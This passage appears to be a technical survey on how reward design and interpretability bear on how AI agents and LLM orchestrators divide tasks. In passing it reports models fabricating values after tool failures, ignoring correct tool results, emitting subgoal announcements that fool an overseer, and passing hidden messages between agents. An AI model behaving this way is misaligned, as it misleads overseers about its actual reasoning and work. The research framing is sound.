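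The training data also influenced which valid steps the models wrote. Models trained on traces with unnecessary calculations produced unnecessary calculations. A short solution may therefore reflect the model's training examples rather than its ability to identify what the question requires.

In a third experiment, reinforcement learning almost erased the effect of bad examples on accuracy. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, first trained a model with 1 billion parameters on worked solutions to GSM8K problems, some of which contained deliberate mistakes. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was right. After this first stage, the average score was 13.8% when every example was corrupted and 43.6% when the examples were correct. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised both to about 60%. When the model started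 with eight three-line examples of incorrect addition instead, it reached 69.3% after GRPO, but without any examples it reached only 35%. Misra and colleagues suggest that the examples mainly teach the format of a solution. The scores cover only final answers, so they do not show whether the model's steps also became correct.

### What theory says about outcomes and steps

Jia and colleagues study an algorithm that learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts, each with only its total reward. The algorithm looks for step rewards that add up to these totals, then trains a policy on them. They prove that if the recordings include often enough the states and actions a good policy would need, this takes more data than process supervision by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. This may seem to make process supervision unnecessary. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit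 Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* reduces the gap to a single factor of the number of steps, relative to a known lower bound for process supervision.

The theorem is about finding a policy with a high return, not the true value of each step. Jia and colleagues point out that errors of opposite sign in the estimated step rewards can cancel. In the key-and-coin world, for example, the original and shaped rewards would fit the recordings equally well, and either would lead to an optimal policy.

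*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) is less favourable to outcome labels because it examines how many examples a program needs to learn to check solutions. When only the answer to an n-step solution is labelled, the program has to work out which step was wrong. Under a condition called "chain non-redundancy", this takes about n/ln n times as many examples as learning from step labels. For 20 steps the predicted ratio is 6.7, and the measured ratio on MATH was 4.8. This does not contradict Jia and colleagues, since learning to act well and learning to locate mistakes are different problems.

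A program that learns to predict whether an answer is right may also learn to check the steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which the program's written reasoning must contain information about which steps are correct: the program predicts outcomes accurately, it cannot do so from superficial features of the solution, and the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome. The student whose two mistakes cancelled is an exception to the last condition.

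These results concern rewards for steps or labels for correct steps. If two solutions to 15 × 12 are correct throughout, every step in both is labeled correct, so even a program that learned the labels perfectly could not use them to choose between the solutions.

### Steps that look the same

An overseer's approval can rank correct decompositions only if the overseer can see a difference between them. Let G(H) be everything an overseer can see when an agent uses hierarchy H, including any text the agent writes. Feedback on visible steps depends on H only through G(H), so Proposition 2.3 of Skalse and colleagues applies here as it did to returns and recordings. If G(H₁) = G(H₂), no amount of this feedback can favour one hierarchy over the other.

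Asking the agent to announce its subgoals makes more of the hierarchy visible if the announcements are accurate. The key-and-coin agent with one skill could learn to print "fetching the key", "fetching the coin" and "leaving" at the right moments while still running that same skill. An overseer who preferred three subtasks would approve of this agent as much as the one that has three options.

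## Language models trained to delegate

When a language model hands work to other models, the software that runs it can record every call, so a trainer can see at least part of the decomposition. Training that scores only the final answer ignores this record, but a trainer can also include the calls, their cost or their duration in the reward. The effect on ties between decompositions depends on whether this extra reward remains when training ends.

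### Training an orchestrator

An orchestrator is a language model that splits a task and hands parts to other model instances, called subagents. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how Moonshot AI trained one. On each turn, the orchestrator can use a tool itself, such as web search, or write instructions for a group of subagents that work in parallel. Each subagent has its own context and returns only its results. Finally, the orchestrator writes an answer, which is scored during training.

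Only the orchestrator learns. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and training treats their reports as observations, like the results of a web search. The Kimi Team chose this arrangement because the correctness of the final answer doesn't show which subagents did their jobs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the field up to May 2026 and finds that freezing the subagents is the most common approach and takes the least compute, although some systems train all the agents together.

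For each problem, the orchestrator makes several attempts, and training makes each one more or less likely in proportion to r − r̄, its reward minus the group's average, as in GRPO. Suppose the task is to look up when ten museums were founded and list them by age. In eight attempts, the orchestrator works alone four times and uses two subagents four times, and three attempts of each kind are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.75, so each correct attempt gets 0.25 and each wrong one gets −0.75. For both kinds, the total is 3 × 0.25 − 0.75 = 0. Attempts with ten subagents would also total zero if three-quarters of them were correct. Scoring the answers therefore does not favor working alone, splitting the task in two or splitting it in ten.

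### Rewards that fade

To avoid a problem it calls "serial collapse", the Kimi Team did not base rewards on answers alone. In serial collapse, the orchestrator comes to do everything itself even though it could run subagents in parallel. The announcement on Kimi's website describes this as a common failure. Published reports rarely describe which decomposition training tends to select when only answers are rewarded. This one does, but neither document gives figures for how often serial collapse happens.

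To prevent the collapse, the Kimi Team added two terms to the reward:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

Here r_perf scores the result of the whole task, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and r_finish rewards it when subagents complete their subtasks. Without r_finish, the orchestrator could earn r_parallel by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do.

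Unlike potential shaping, these terms don't cancel over an episode. Suppose the first term adds 0.01 per subagent and every plan has an accuracy of 0.75. Working alone then scores 0.75 on average, using two subagents scores 0.77, and using ten scores 0.85. The second term is the same for two subagents as for ten if they all finish. The orchestrator also seems able to earn it without useful work, since a subagent that repeats another's look-up still finishes. Neither term depends on whether the orchestrator uses what the subagents send back.

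The Kimi Team reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training to optimise the final model for the task itself. The three plans then each score 0.75 again. The final objective has the same ties as one that never included the extra terms, so if the finished model still prefers ten subagents to one among equally accurate plans, that preference comes from what it learned earlier in training.

A simple new model shows how this could work. Suppose the orchestrator delegates with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a number that training adjusts, and that delegating is exactly as accurate as working alone but earns a bonus b. The expected reward rises with θ at a rate of p(1 − p)b. Once b is zero, the rate is also zero and p stops changing. If training follows this slope exactly with a constant step size, the final p depends only on the starting p and the total bonus over training. The table starts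 from p = 5% and gives the total bonus as a multiple of the amount needed to raise p to 50%.

| Total bonus during training | Final probability of delegating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 89% |
| 2 | 95% |

All five orchestrators are optimal under the final objective and differ only because of the earlier bonus. In practice, training estimates the slope from a limited number of attempts, so p would also drift at random after the bonus was removed, and training on other tasks could change it.

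Zhang describes the two extra terms as "transient scaffolds" that help the orchestrator start delegating but would do harm if they stayed. The survey also warns that an orchestrator may stop delegating as the terms shrink, and suggests that reducing them gradually helps. For that to happen, something would have to favour working alone, such as mistakes in the subagents' reports. An exact tie between working alone and delegating would not cause it.

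It is unclear whether the temporary rewards had a lasting effect. According to Zhang, Moonshot has not published the exact schedule for λ₁ and λ₂, or enough ablations (comparisons of training with and without a particular component) for others to reproduce the method. The most useful ablation for this question would be to train one orchestrator with both terms and another without them, then compare how often each delegates on tasks where delegation does not affect accuracy.

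Zhang's survey and the Kimi Team's technical report also describe r_parallel differently. Zhang describes it as a reward for being faster than a single agent, while the Kimi Team labels it an "instantiation reward", which suggests that creating subagents is enough to earn it. Under Zhang's description, a useless subagent would earn nothing. The Kimi Team's label fits better with the team's stated reason for adding r_finish.

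### Tokens and time

The Kimi Team also limited how long an attempt could take, and it does not mention relaxing this limit as training went on. The limit applies to "critical steps", which measure how long a plan takes when subagents work in parallel. An attempt consists of stages t = 1, 2, …, T. In each stage, the orchestrator takes some steps of its own, usually one, and may then wait for a group of subagents. The stage lasts until the slowest of them finishes:

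critical steps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t)),

where S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by subagent i.

In the museum task, suppose each look-up takes three steps and 2,000 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Each subagent adds 1,000 tokens for its instructions and report. The orchestrator needs one step to create a group of subagents and one to write the answer. With two subagents, each looks up five museums in 15 steps, so the plan takes 1 + 15 + 1 = 17 critical steps. All the numbers here are invented, and the next table uses them to compare three plans that each have an accuracy of 0.75.

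| | Alone | Two subagents | Ten subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20,000 | 22,000 | 30,000 |
| Total steps | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Critical steps | 31 | 17 | 5 |
| Accuracy minus 0.005 per 1,000 tokens | **0.650** | 0.640 | 0.600 |
| Accuracy minus 0.005 per critical step | 0.595 | 0.665 | **0.725** |
| Accuracy minus 0.004 per 1,000 tokens and 0.001 per critical step | 0.639 | **0.645** | 0.625 |

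Penalizing only tokens favors an orchestrator that works alone, while penalizing only elapsed time favors ten subagents. With both penalties, two subagents do best whenever the penalty for 1,000 tokens is between 1.5 and 7 times the penalty for a critical step. The best plan therefore depends on what the designer wants to save, as it does with a penalty for switching options. That may be a good reason to choose a plan, but it doesn't make that plan the natural way to divide the task.

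Unlike a charge, a limit only separates plans that fit within it from plans that don't. A limit of 20 critical steps would rule out working alone but leave two and ten subagents tied. A limit of 40 would leave all three plans tied. A limit of 31 total steps would rule out both plans that delegate. So the final objective in *Kimi K2.5* has the original ties only among plans that fit within the limit.

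The Kimi Team also chose training tasks that were difficult for an agent working alone. Many required wide searches across independent sources, or several lines of reasoning that had to be combined at the end, so a single agent would struggle to finish them within its limits on steps and tool calls. The prompts did not tell the orchestrator to delegate. Kimi's announcement says the limit on critical steps "makes sequential execution impractical". On such tasks, a single agent that runs out of steps gives a worse answer, so the reward for the answer favours delegation.

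Penalties on tokens or time also leave many ties. Ten museums can be divided equally between two subagents in 126 ways, each using 22,000 tokens and 17 critical steps. A nine-to-one split uses the same number of tokens but takes 29 critical steps, so only the time penalty distinguishes it from the equal splits.

### What the trained orchestrator gained

On the Kimi Team's benchmarks, delegating and working alone did not tie. The table gives scores for the same model with and without subagents.

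| Benchmark | Single agent | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (difficult research questions) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test of large tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 |

Part of the gain seems to come from memory. When the single agent could discard its history to free up context, its BrowseComp score rose to 74.9, which reduced the gap from 17.8 points to 3.5. Delegation also saved time on WideSearch, where a single agent took 3 to 4.5 times as long to reach the same score.

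These results give a good reason to delegate on tasks of this kind, but they don't show why the orchestrator learned to delegate or why it divides tasks the way it does. In the published training curves, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rise together. This could be because delegation improved the answers, or because of the temporary rewards or the limit on critical steps. The comparison between one agent and many also doesn't show whether a different division among the subagents would have scored just as well.

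### Rewards that stay

Other researchers treat economy or parallel work as goals in their own right, so these rewards are part of what the finished orchestrator is supposed to maximise. Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters, called ParaManager, to direct larger models and tools. It can make up to four calls at once and has up to 12 rounds to finish. Its reward is the sum of four parts:

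R = R_task + R_fmt + R_div + R_eff.

R_task is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and R_fmt is the share of rounds in which ParaManager used the required format. The other two parts concern how it divides the work:

- R_div is for diversity. Half of it is for making at least a set number of calls per round on average, and half is for using at least a set number of different tools.
- R_eff is for efficiency. Half depends on the length of the attempt in tokens, and half on the total cost of the tools. Each half gets full marks up to a target, then falls steadily to zero at twice the target. For cost C and target C_tar, for example, the score above the target is max(0, (2C_tar − C)/C_tar).

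Suppose the required average is two calls per round. An orchestrator that makes one call at a time loses the half of R_div that depends on this average, while those that make two or four at a time both receive it. The efficiency reward also leaves ties below its targets. With a target of 20 units, plans that use 10 and 20 units both get the full reward, while a plan that uses 30 gets half. Such thresholds reward some parallel work and moderate resource use, but they don't distinguish among the plans that meet the requirements.

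The extra rewards can also do more than break ties. Each of the four parts has a maximum of 1. A correct attempt in the right format scores 2 if it gets nothing for diversity or efficiency. A wrong attempt with full marks on the other three parts scores 3, so training would favour the wrong attempt. This comparison is new and describes an extreme case. Yuan and colleagues report strong results on several benchmarks, so the extra rewards don't seem to have made their orchestrator's answers inaccurate. Still, a designer who wants the extra rewards only to break ties between equally accurate plans would need to give them much smaller weights.

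Another solution is to limit computation only after a model has become accurate enough. The Kimi Team describes a method of this kind, called Toggle, for shortening a model's responses. Training alternates between two phases. In one, the model gets the ordinary reward. In the other, a correct response must also stay within a token budget to earn its reward, but only on problems where the model's average accuracy is above a threshold. The budget for each problem comes from the lengths of the model's own correct responses at the start of training.

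When the Kimi Team tested Toggle on an earlier model, responses became 25–30% shorter with almost no loss of performance. Toggle includes phases without a budget because models trained under rigid budgets later had trouble using extra tokens on harder problems. The same approach could use token use as a tie-breaker between decompositions, although an accuracy threshold doesn't guarantee that the plans being compared are exactly tied.

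### Comparing plans from the same point

A more direct way to judge a decomposition is a counterfactual comparison, in which the trainer keeps everything up to a decision the same, changes only the decision, and compares what follows. Zhang explains why ordinary training records are not enough for this. If the orchestrator always delegates at a certain point, the records contain no examples of what happens when it doesn't, so the trainer can't use them to determine what delegation contributed.

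Running both alternatives solves that problem, but it does not break ties. The comparison estimates

D = (expected reward of plan A) − (expected reward of plan B).

If both plans are correct 75% of the time and the reward depends only on the answer, D is zero, and more attempts bring the estimate closer to zero. With few attempts, one plan often looks better by chance. If the trainer runs each plan four times, one will have more successes than the other about two-thirds of the time. If the reward also includes the charge of 0.005 per 1,000 tokens, D is 0.65 − 0.64 = 0.01 in favour of working alone over using two subagents, and all of that difference comes from the charge.

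*E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines a comparison of this kind with a reward for low cost. Its orchestrator, a model with 7 billion parameters, first proposes a milestone (an intermediate goal). It then writes a plan that lists the milestone's subtasks, their dependencies on one another, and the model that should carry out each one. After seeing the results, it proposes another milestone or gives its answer.

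During training, the software goes back to randomly chosen decisions, has the orchestrator make them again, and runs everything that follows. It can replace a milestone and its plan, or only the plan. Each decision then gets three rewards.

The performance reward uses the number of attempts n that followed from the decision and the number of successes k. It is the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of an imaginary decision with no successes in n attempts, assuming that all success rates were equally likely beforehand. Written with the beta function B, this is

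R_perf = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1).

The reward is 0.5 for zero successes in four attempts, 0.976 for three, and 0.996 for four. Two plans that each succeed three times out of four still tie. One success in one attempt gives only 0.833, because it is weaker evidence than four out of four. Two equally good plans can therefore get different rewards if the software happens to test one more often.

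The cost reward compares a decision with its siblings, the alternatives tried from the same point:

R_cost = (average cost of the siblings − cost of this decision) / (standard deviation of their costs).

The full formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the three museum plans were siblings and cost were measured in tokens, the formula would give them 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39, so working alone would rank first.

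Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences. If the plans used 20,000, 20,100 and 20,200 tokens instead, their rewards would be 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Saving 100 tokens would then count for more than saving 2,000 did in the previous case. Even a trivial difference in token use can therefore produce a strong preference between plans that are otherwise tied.

The third reward, completeness, is 1 if the plan is well formed and runs successfully, and 0 otherwise. A well-formed plan has all the required fields, no circular dependencies, and an available model for each subtask. Despite its name, the reward doesn't favour more detailed plans, and the three museum plans would all get 1.

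Liu and colleagues rescaled each reward separately and took a weighted sum. They also trained a version without the cost reward. The results below are averages over two or three benchmarks of each type. Models with 7 billion parameters carried out the subtasks.

| | Mathematics | Household tasks and shopping | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance with the cost reward | 52.3 | 66.5 | 14.2 |
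| Performance without it | 50.6 | 65.1 | 13.5 |
| Tokens per task with the cost reward | 6,200 | 3,300 | 10,400 |
| Tokens per task without it | 11,300 | 5,700 | 12,900 |
| Increase in tokens without it | 82% | 73% | 24% |

Without the cost reward, training still favoured correct answers and valid plans, but the plans it settled on were much more expensive. Performance fell by only 0.7 to 1.7 points, and the smallest of these differences is close to the variation between repeated runs. This is probably the clearest evidence here that rewarding outcomes does little to determine how an orchestrator divides its work, and that a lasting cost penalty can change that division. The cheaper plans did perform slightly better, however, so the cost reward may also have helped training find good plans.

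How the orchestrator writes its plans also mattered. None of the three rewards depends on elapsed time, yet between 17% and 40% of the calls ran in parallel, compared with none in the systems Liu and colleagues tested against. Running two independent subtasks at once uses the same number of tokens as running them one after the other, so the rewards are the same for both schedules. The software runs them in parallel because it starts each subtask as soon as the ones it depends on have finished.

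## Looking inside the system

Inspecting the program or network that produces the behaviour might distinguish two hierarchies with the same flat policy, which no recording of behaviour can do. Suppose each key-and-coin agent stores the name of its current option in a variable. The variable changes after the first and third moves in the agent with three options, but never changes in the agent with one skill. An observer who can read it can therefore tell the two agents apart after a single episode.

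A neural network computes each action by passing lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. These numbers are unlabeled, so researchers have to work out whether anything in them corresponds to a subgoal. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, using tasks whose subgoals they had defined themselves.

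### Networks that imitate an expert

In the first task, an agent moves through a 7 × 7 grid with four walls and must visit eight coloured cells in a particular order. Stepping on the wrong colour ends the episode. The colours come in fixed pairs, so colour 1 always follows colour 0, and each pair counts as one subgoal. In the second task, a simulated four-legged robot (the "ant") has to reach coloured areas by controlling its eight joints. Each colour is a subgoal.

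The researchers trained networks to predict an expert's next action from everything observed so far. The recordings contained no rewards or subgoal labels. Each training task had three subgoals, while the test tasks had six in the grid and four for the ant. None of the transitions between subgoals in either test had appeared in training.

The grid expert was a program that calculates shortest paths, and it may have no options. The "true" subgoals therefore describe how the researchers built the tasks, not necessarily what the network represents.

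### Decoding a subgoal

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the activations at one layer and estimates which subgoal the agent is pursuing. Researchers train it on labelled examples without changing the network. In the six-layer grid network, the probes' accuracy rose from about 30% to about 50% around the middle layers. Guessing among four equally common subgoals would give 25%. Some errors are unavoidable, because the first steps towards a red cell may also lead towards a green one. The probes assigned more probability to the correct subgoal as the agent got closer to it.

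A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the subgoal. The key-and-coin agent with one skill has to represent where it is and what it holds. A probe could decode "fetching the coin" from "has the key, lacks the coin" without error, even though the agent has no option for fetching the coin. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) similarly argues that when a model infers an agent's goals, accurate inference alone does not establish that the representation has a causal role.

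To test for use, researchers change the representation and see whether the behaviour follows. The standard method is activation patching, which Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe as three runs:

1. Run the network on the original input and save its activations.
2. Run it on an altered input that lacks the information of interest.
3. Repeat one of the runs, but replace the activations of one component with those saved from the other.

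A component is necessary for the behaviour if putting its altered activation into the original run spoils the behaviour, and sufficient if putting its original activation into the altered run restores it.

In the key-and-coin world, we could save the option variable while the first agent is fetching the coin, then copy it into the same agent at the start of a new episode. If the agent goes east instead of west, it uses the variable. Changing an unused copy of the same information would have no effect, even if a probe could read that copy accurately.

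### Steering towards a subgoal

Kobayashi and colleagues also intervened on their networks. For each subgoal, they trained a controller while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Each controller is a matrix U that changes the activations e at one layer to e + Ue. They then used the true subgoal labels to switch on the controllers in the order the test required. The networks completed the new, longer tasks with a high success rate.

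Probes could read the subgoal from the middle layers to the end of the network, but steering worked best near the middle, so the two methods point to different locations for the subgoal. Steering may work less well in later layers because the network has mostly finished turning the subgoal into an action by then.

Steering a network with a trained controller shows that the network can act on a signal, but not that it normally does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute about this. Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that interventions can activate "dormant pathways" and so misrepresent how a network works. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the network. That may be enough for a designer who wants to steer an agent, but it isn't enough for an inspector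 who wants to know how the agent works without intervention.

### Finding subgoals without labels

The controllers so far depended on the researchers' labels. Kobayashi and colleagues next trained a "metacontroller", a second network that learns which controllers to apply and when to change them. At each step t it proposes a code z̃ₜ, and a gate βₜ between 0 and 1 mixes this with the previous code:

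zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁.

A gate value near 0 keeps the old code, and a value near 1 replaces it. Another part of the metacontroller turns the code into a matrix U. During this training, the part that proposes codes receives the whole recording, including the future, because an agent's goal often becomes clear only later. The gate depends only on the past, so it can also work when the agent acts on its own.

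Training minimises the error in predicting the expert's actions plus α times a measure of how much information the codes carry. This objective does not directly penalise switching, but the gate still stayed close to 0 most of the time and rose to nearly 1 when the true subgoal changed.

The codes also affected where the ant went in situations other than the ones they came from. When the researchers inserted a "go to blue" code partway through a run, the ant's success rate at reaching blue rose from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that never occurred in that order during training, the success rate rose from 10% to 24%. Most attempts still failed in both cases.

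### Frozen and joint training

These results came from a base network whose weights were frozen while the metacontroller learned. The researchers used a rate-distortion curve to compare this with training both networks together on the same objective. The curve shows how much prediction error (distortion) remains for each amount of information in the codes (rate). The setting α controls how heavily the objective penalizes that information.

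The next table uses invented numbers to show how the price selects a solution. Each total is the error plus α times the information.

| Solution | Information | Error | Total if α = 0.1 | Total if α = 1 | Total if α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague codes | 2 | 9 | 9.2 | 11 | **17** |
| One code per subgoal | 4 | 3 | 3.4 | **7** | 19 |
| Extra detail about each move | 8 | 2 | **2.8** | 10 | 34 |

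The middle solution is best for every α between 0.25 and 3, because adding a little information to the vague codes removes most of the error, and adding more removes hardly any. With a frozen base network, the measured curves had the same kind of jump exactly where the switches lined up with the subgoals. A wide range of α values therefore led to the right boundaries.

Joint training also minimised the objective, but its curve lacked this structure. For most values of α, the metacontroller switched once, at the start, and then kept the same code, so the whole episode was again a single skill.

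A likely reason, which goes beyond the paper's own explanation, is that a base network that is still being trained can learn to turn one code into a complete route. That code would need no more information than a separate code for each subgoal, as with Jiang and colleagues' colour patterns. A frozen network cannot learn to interpret such a code, so the metacontroller has to steer it using what its activations already represent. If these represent one subgoal at a time, the code has to change at each boundary between subgoals.

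The difference mattered when the agents had to learn the longer test tasks from a single reward at the end. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the pretrained network failed because random variation in single actions produced a complete solution only about once in a million attempts. Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a policy to choose codes for the frozen network's metacontroller, with each code staying in force until the gate switched. This policy reached a high success rate. Success stayed near zero for a million episodes with both the jointly trained metacontroller and one that had to replace its code at every step, although the latter started out better than most of the alternatives.

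Some details of the comparison limit how much of the result we can attribute to freezing the base network. In the grid, the jointly trained base network started from random weights, so it lacked pretraining as well as freezing. The ant is a cleaner test because joint training there began from the pretrained network. The researchers also judged by hand which solutions had switches that matched the subgoals, and they plotted the curves for one randomly chosen pretrained network. For each method, they chose the settings that gave the best results in the final reinforcement learning, so rewards from the new task helped select the metacontroller. The tasks had a clear hierarchical structure, and Kobayashi and colleagues caution that their success in such a controlled setting may not carry over to larger models.

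Here, a fixed representation learned from earlier data breaks the tie between decompositions. In the grid recordings, the two colours of a pair always appeared together while the pairs appeared in many orders, so a predictor can benefit from treating each pair as a unit. Other recordings might have produced different units. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a related dependence on earlier training. Reinforcement learning turned short chains of simplifying steps into reusable higher-level strategies, but this depended more on whether the pretraining data contained sustained chains than on how often such steps appeared overall.

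### Many explanations of one network

Internal evidence may also fit several explanations. Méloux and colleagues examined this by training a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to check exhaustively.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the task with everything else removed. They found 85 that made no mistakes. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 altogether.

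They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's variables should. Even this test left 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network, with at least one for each algorithm.

The first search tests only whether a circuit, or part of the network, gives the right outputs. This is another comparison of behaviour, so some ambiguity is unsurprising. The second search uses interventions and is more demanding, but it did not identify the algorithm either. Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number found by the first search rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This fits the earlier evidence that varied tasks can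 narrow the choice between hierarchies.

The same problem appears in language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 works out who receives something in a sentence, and found two subnetworks, or circuits, that each did this with 100% accuracy. Together they contained 2,351 connections but shared only 96, or 4.1%. The search penalised overlap, so the result shows that such pairs exist, but not that two ordinary searches would usually differ this much. Chen and colleagues still consider the circuits meaningful because each has a causal effect on the task, but they reject the idea that any one of them is the mechanism.

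One reply is that different circuits can be partial views of the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In a control experiment with small networks that used two different rules, the same tests detected the difference. This doesn't remove the ambiguity in the XOR network, where the competing explanations involve different algorithms.

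Conclusions about neurons can also depend on how researchers intervene on them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than giving them values from another input. Alternative circuits were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was low.

Another reply, from Méloux and colleagues, is that an explanation may not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. They doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would settle the matter, since a rival with one more neuron could be just as accurate. In terms of ambiguity tolerance, an inspector who asks whether an agent has a lasting subgoal does not need a complete account of the network. If every explanation that passes the tests includes such a subgoal, the other differences between them don't matter for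 this purpose. If only some include it, the question is still open. Kobayashi and colleagues did not look for rival explanations of their networks, so we can't yet say which case applies there.

### Replacing a delegated answer

A record of the calls between language models is much easier to read than activations, but it doesn't show whether the orchestrator used the replies. The orchestrator could call ten subagents and then answer from memory. Models do sometimes reject correct results from tools. In *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), which examined four models on four sets of mathematics problems, such rejections accounted for at least 15% of the errors in every combination. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) documents models stating a value even though a tool returned nothing usable.

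We can do the equivalent of activation patching by changing a subagent's reply and continuing from there. Suppose the list of museums includes the British Museum (1753), the Louvre (1793) and the Prado (1819). If we change the subagent's date for the Louvre to 1733, an orchestrator that relies on the reply should put the Louvre before the British Museum. Changing the date to 1803 wouldn't test this, because the order would stay the same whether or not the orchestrator relied on the reply.

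Language models often give different answers to the same input, so the test needs a baseline. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that replaces what an agent observed at one step and then runs the rest of the task many times. For the baseline, the software resamples the agent's decision at that step without changing anything else. If the museum order changed in 40 of 100 runs with the false date and in 10 of 100 without it, the false date probably affected about 30 runs.

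Another control is needed because any message might distract the model that receives it. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) gave models a helper's message about a completely different question. This changed about 4% to 30% of the answers the models had given alone, while simply rerunning the models changed none. A model can therefore change its answer because it received a message, regardless of what the message says. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) separates the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message, in models that exchange activations instead of text. It concludes that a system's overall score does not show which effect is present.

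The evidence is most convincing when the system changes its answer to the one the false reply implies. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports such a case, also with messages made of numbers. On a synthetic task, the receiving model was right 8.6% of the time without a message, 9.3% with a message from an example with a different answer, and 72.9% with the correct message. When the researchers replaced the fact given to the sender, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of examples, and in 72.9% it chose the answer that matched the new fact.

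An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because other agents may have supplied the same information. In one example from *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), four agents all calculated 49. After the researchers removed one, the model that wrote the final answer received three matching results and still gave 49. Any of the four replies would have looked unnecessary in such a test, although the system needed at least one source for its answer. To detect this dependence, researchers have to replace several replies at once. In another example, removing one agent made a correct final answer wrong, even though two of the remaining agents still gave the correct answer.

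How important an agent seems also depends on whether it is removed or replaced. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, compared these tests in a planning game based on Minecraft. In systems with an orchestrator, removing agents made a few of them seem very important, partly because the system can't run properly without an orchestrator. Giving agents a different language model but the same roles spread the importance more evenly. The researchers also asked a language model to predict what would happen if they removed an agent. Its predictions were wrong in 30–52% of cases, usually because it expected success where the system failed, so they found no reliable substitute for running the altered system.

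A replacement test can distinguish an orchestrator that relies on its subagents from one that ignores them, even if both make the same calls and give the same final answer. It does not rank ways of dividing the work. In each of the 126 equal splits of the museum task, a false date should change the list in the same way, whichever subagent reports it.

Designers can also build systems in which the answer has to depend on the intermediate result. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) had models produce an intermediate structure, such as a checklist or a program trace, and tested whether the answer followed from the structure when it changed. Some capable models seemed to bypass the trace and work out the answer directly from the program. Having an external tool compute the answer from the structure nearly closed the gap between the two for larger models. On one dataset, a model with 2 billion parameters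 still had a gap of 0.26, compared with at most 0.02 for models with 7 to 8 billion.
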